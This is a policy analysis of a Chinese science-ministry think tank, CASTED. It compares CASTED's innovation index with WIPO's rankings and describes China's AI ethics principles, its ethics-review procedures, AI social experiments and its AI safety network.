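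Admissions like these do the ministry less harm than they might seem to, because low productivity reflects on the whole economy and few readers would blame the science ministry for it. CASTED's usual remedy also suits a science ministry. When the 2022–2023 edition came out, CASTED researcher Xuan Zhaohui told Chen that China should invest more intensively in innovation and reform its science system. The published weaknesses are a reason to trust the tables, but they don't show whether CASTED would publish a finding that embarrassed its own minister.

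A better test is to compare CASTED's index with an outside ranking, the Global Innovation Index. It is published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and covers more than three times as many economies as CASTED's original 40. *China rises to global innovation top 10* (Xinhua, 2025) reports that WIPO ranked China tenth in 2025, while CASTED's 2025 report ranked it ninth. The year before, WIPO ranked China 11th (Zeng, 2024, *世界知识产权组织:中国是10年来创新力上升最快经济体之一*) and CASTED ranked it tenth. A difference of one place is trivial between indexes that use different countries and indicators.

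The two rankings were much further apart a decade earlier. China has climbed 25 places in WIPO's index since 2013, according to XJTLU's *Global Innovation Index 2025 Released* (2025), so it must have been 35th then. CASTED's 2013 report had it 19th. Part of that difference comes from the choice of countries, because small economies missing from CASTED's list could rank above China in WIPO's. CASTED's indicators of size probably also raised China's rank. If CASTED was too generous to China, it was more so in 2013 than now. China's rise is even steeper in WIPO's index than in CASTED's.

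WIPO's 2022 index rated China strong in knowledge, technology and creative outputs and weakest in institutions, according to *China Jumps to 11th Overall in 2022 Global Innovation Index* (2022), a summary by the American technology think tank ITIF. CASTED's index similarly shows strong knowledge creation and weaker governance. The two results are not fully independent, since CASTED takes its patent data from WIPO, but shared patent data can't explain why both rate China's institutions poorly.

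The order at the top differs more. WIPO puts Switzerland first and the United States third, while CASTED puts the United States first, as expected from an index that counts shares of world totals. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024) warns that changes in rank from one year to the next partly reflect changes in method. The same warning applies to CASTED's index, especially when comparing the 2025 report with the editions that covered 40 countries.

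## AI principles, ethics review and research on social effects

China's science ministry sponsored two of the country's earliest national texts on AI ethics. Public accounts of how the texts came about mention quite a few people and institutions but not CASTED, even though it does strategy research for the ministry.

### Eight principles from a ministry committee

On June 17, 2019, the ministry's AI governance expert committee, formed about three months earlier, published eight principles for responsible AI, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the principles with notes on how they were drafted.

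| Principle | Main content |
|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | AI should serve human well-being and respect human rights |
| Fairness and justice | Developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products |
| Inclusivity and sharing | Disadvantaged groups should get help to adapt, and no one should monopolise data or platforms |
| Respect for privacy | People have a right to know and to choose, and better ways to withdraw consent |
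| Safety and control | Systems should become more transparent, reliable and traceable |
| Shared responsibility | Developers, users and others should know who answers for what |
| Open collaboration | Countries should cooperate while respecting each other's approaches |
| Agile governance | Regulators should deal with risks as they appear and study those of more advanced AI |

The committee set no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, calls the principles "aspirational". It also lists them as "enacted" by the central government, which makes them sound more like a law than they are.

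New America lists seven committee members. The chairman, Xue Lan, is a policy scholar at Tsinghua University. Four others came from Peking University, Shanghai University, East China University of Political Science and Law, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two from the companies JD.com and Megvii. The list includes no officials, whereas Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe a committee of ministry officials and government think tank experts. The membership may have changed later, but neither account puts anyone from CASTED on the committee.

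The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who was not on the committee, reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. CASTED or the ministry's AI research centre could have done the same or prepared papers for the members, but it isn't publicly known who did the committee's staff work. Other groups had already published similar ideas. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its principles on May 28, and an industry alliance released a draft pledge three days later.

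### The 2021 norms

The same committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI on September 25, 2021, to spell out the 2019 principles. According to the science ministry's notice, the norms consist of six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones. The basic requirements are to improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and raise people's understanding of ethics.

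The 18 specific requirements apply to managing, developing, supplying and using AI. "Managing" includes strategic planning, making policies and standards, and allocating resources, so on paper the norms also apply to the officials who write AI plans, and arguably to a think tank that helps them.

The norms aren't binding either, according to the OECD's database of AI policies. CSET notes in the introduction to its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the text has no enforcement procedure or punishments.

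The ministry said the drafting involved research on particular topics, joint writing and a round of consultation. CASTED would have been most useful for the research, but the ministry didn't say who did it. The only documented link between CASTED and either text is their shared connection to the ministry.

### How ethics review works

The government later issued binding rules, starting with general opinions on the ethics of science in 2022. In 2023 it issued trial measures for ethics review, in which a committee examines a project before and while it runs. The science ministry led the 2023 measures, which cover the life sciences and other fields as well as AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes their approach as self-review by the institution, with a second review by experts for high-risk projects.

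In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments published trial measures for ethics review specifically for AI. These keep the basic system set out in the 2023 measures and refer back to them for matters such as the make-up of committees and expert panels.

An AI research or development project in China needs review if it may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. This criterion is very broad, and the project leader is the first to judge whether it applies. "Public order" probably also has a political meaning. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* says, in its summary of an earlier draft, that reviewers would have to confirm that a technology doesn't undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

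An ordinary review under the 2026 measures has five steps:

1. The project leader applies to the institution's ethics committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, funding and expected users, assesses the ethical risks, and includes an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the rules.
2. The committee decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use.
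3. At least five members meet, with a mix of expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Within 30 days the committee approves the project, approves it with changes or rejects it.
4. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. If the grounds are good enough, the committee makes a new decision within seven working days.
5. The committee normally checks an approved project again at least once every 12 months, and can suspend or end it if the risks have changed.

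Two committee members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, but the project goes through the full procedure if either member has doubts. In a public emergency, the committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours.

The committee assesses six things: whether the project's benefits outweigh its risks; how training data is chosen and bias prevented; whether users can intervene in the system; whether the developers explain how it works; whether they keep logs that make decisions traceable; and whether they protect private data. Five of these criteria closely match the basic requirements of the 2021 norms. The sixth, transparency, was already part of the 2019 principles. The voluntary texts of 2019 and 2021 thus became something close to a checklist for compulsory review.

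### When outside experts review a project again

Three kinds of AI project need a second review:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health

Software that changes patients' medication without asking a doctor would belong to the third group. If a private company in Shanghai wants to develop such software, its own committee first has up to 30 days to review the project. If the committee approves, the company applies to the city's authorities, who appoint a panel of experts to judge whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable result. The panel has another 30 days to answer, so the two reviews can take 60 days, not counting revisions, extensions or the time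 between them. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion, and normally checks the project at least every six months. A company owned by the central government would apply to the responsible ministry instead of the city.

A large exception lets a project skip the expert review if it already needs registration or approval under the rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI, and if those rules include ethical requirements. Many public chatbots already go through such procedures, so the category for public opinion may lead to fewer expert reviews than its wording suggests. None of the articles Geopolitechs translates requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although its introduction describes a "dual-track" system with that requirement. If anything, the exception points towards less duplication.

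A more basic weakness is that outside experts never review most projects. The first committee usually belongs to the institution that wants the project to go ahead. The measures require institutions to let their committees work independently, but members may still find it hard to reject a product their employer depends on for revenue. Violating the measures can at least bring penalties under existing laws on data, cybersecurity and scientific research, unlike violating the 2021 norms.

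### What changed when the industry ministry took over

The 2026 measures add support for companies. Local authorities and ministries can set up service centres that review projects for institutions without a suitable committee. A centre may also carry out expert reviews, but not of a project it has already reviewed. The departments promised standards, training, shared datasets and help for small firms. According to China Electronics News, some of this is meant to reduce the cost of compliance and make up for a shortage of tools and standards.

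*Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes the expert Wei Yiming, who called the measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing ethics system. That is a fair description of the procedure. For example, the three categories for expert review were already on the high-risk list in 2023. But the division of work between the ministries changed. The science ministry still coordinates ethics oversight for science as a whole, while the industry ministry leads on AI and interprets the measures with other departments. The two ministries jointly draw up the list of projects for expert review.

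The industry ministry has already started to put the measures into practice. In May 2026 it announced a pilot programme, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported. The programme begins in provinces that have national pilot zones for AI "industrial innovation and application". These zones belong to the industry ministry's scheme and are separate from the science ministry's AI pilot zones, which date from 2019.

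The change means that CASTED's parent ministry no longer has the main say on AI ethics rules. A CASTED researcher who wanted a fourth category on the list could still go through the science ministry, but would also have to convince the industry ministry, which has its own think tanks. CASTED may have a better chance of a role in monitoring. Institutions must register their committees and high-risk AI projects on a national platform and submit yearly reports, and the science ministry shares this information with other departments. These records could show how often committees reject projects, or whether experts overrule the committees. CASTED would be a sensible choice to analyse them, though there is no sign yet that it has the job.

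### Research on what AI does to people

To weigh risks against benefits, an ethics committee needs some idea of how similar systems have affected people. The 2026 measures also require it to consider "algorithmic exploitation", a term that Geopolitechs connects with ride-hailing and food delivery platforms. A committee could examine a delivery app's code in detail and still not know whether riders would work longer hours.

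Studies of AI ethics, employment and public attitudes would suit CASTED, but its own are much harder to find than its innovation index. It may have written some for officials only.

The China Research Institute for Science Popularization has studied public attitudes to AI. It belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which may be confused with CASTED. *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* ("Analysis of Chinese citizens' understanding of and attitudes to AI"), by Tang Delong and colleagues (2025), uses China's fourteenth national survey of scientific literacy. It first reviews earlier research, which found that better-educated people understood AI's uses better and supported it more, while older people and workers in traditional industries were more likely to feel anxious about it or resist it. In those studies, acceptance also depended on whether people could understand how a system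 worked and on their experience of using it.

Surveys like this help a government predict where it will meet resistance, but they measure attitudes to AI rather than its effects. For example, a clerk who isn't worried about AI may still lose her job to it.

Chinese policymakers have another method for studying effects, the "AI social experiment", an organised study of how an AI application changes people, workplaces or communities. The science ministry's 2019 guidelines for its AI pilot zones included such experiments among the zones' tasks. The basic design is to measure conditions, introduce the technology in some places but not in others, and then measure again.

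Imagine that a city gives diagnostic software to half of its clinics. Before the trial, nurses in both groups work ten hours of overtime a week. A year later, the figure is seven hours in the clinics with the software and nine in the others. The second group shows that overtime would probably have fallen by an hour anyway, so the estimated effect of the software is:

(7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 hours a week

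The estimate depends on a fair comparison. If the city chose its best-run clinics for the software, they might have improved faster than the others even without it. Pilot zones have the same problem on a larger scale. The cities that become pilot zones are likely to be richer and better at using technology than most, so their results may not apply to a poor county. A year may also be too short to see changes in hiring or training.

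University researchers, notably Su Jun's group at Tsinghua, have done much to promote the method in China. It is unclear whether CASTED has run an experiment of its own.

### Severe risks and the AI safety network

In the Chinese text reproduced by Sun Yat-sen University (2024), the last of the committee's 2019 principles includes continued research on the risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity (人类). New America's translation has "society" instead, which weakens the sense that the danger could concern everyone. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) find that worries about catastrophic risks first gained a significant place in Chinese policy with the 2021 norms, which called for keeping AI "always under human control". The 2019 wording is vaguer, but it suggests that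 the idea had reached the ministry's advisers two years earlier.

China's main organisation for international work on such risks is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its founders present it as the Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, its main purpose was to represent China abroad, and it seemed to have no separate staff or budget. Some of its members test AI models, but the association, unlike the British institute, did not do so itself.

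CASTED is not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance list the same eight institutions:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
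- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development

The last two belong to the industry ministry. None of the eight is an institute of the science ministry.

Membership is an imperfect guide to who works on AI safety. DigiChina notes that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which exists to work on safety, is missing too. But *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 study by the American think tank IAPS, also leaves CASTED out of the five most promising Chinese partners for foreign safety institutes. CASTED studies policy and doesn't test models, but that can't be the whole reason, because one of the five, Tsinghua's governance institute, also focuses on policy. International standing probably matters more. Xue Lan, who heads the Tsinghua institute, has signed joint statements on AI risk with Western scientists, and others who helped build the network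 include a former vice foreign minister and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

The science ministry does have a link to the network through Xue, who chaired the ministry's governance committee, and Yi Zeng, who sat on it. Singer and colleagues count both among the network's builders. The industry ministry has a more direct role through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under its guidance. The alliance has published safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.
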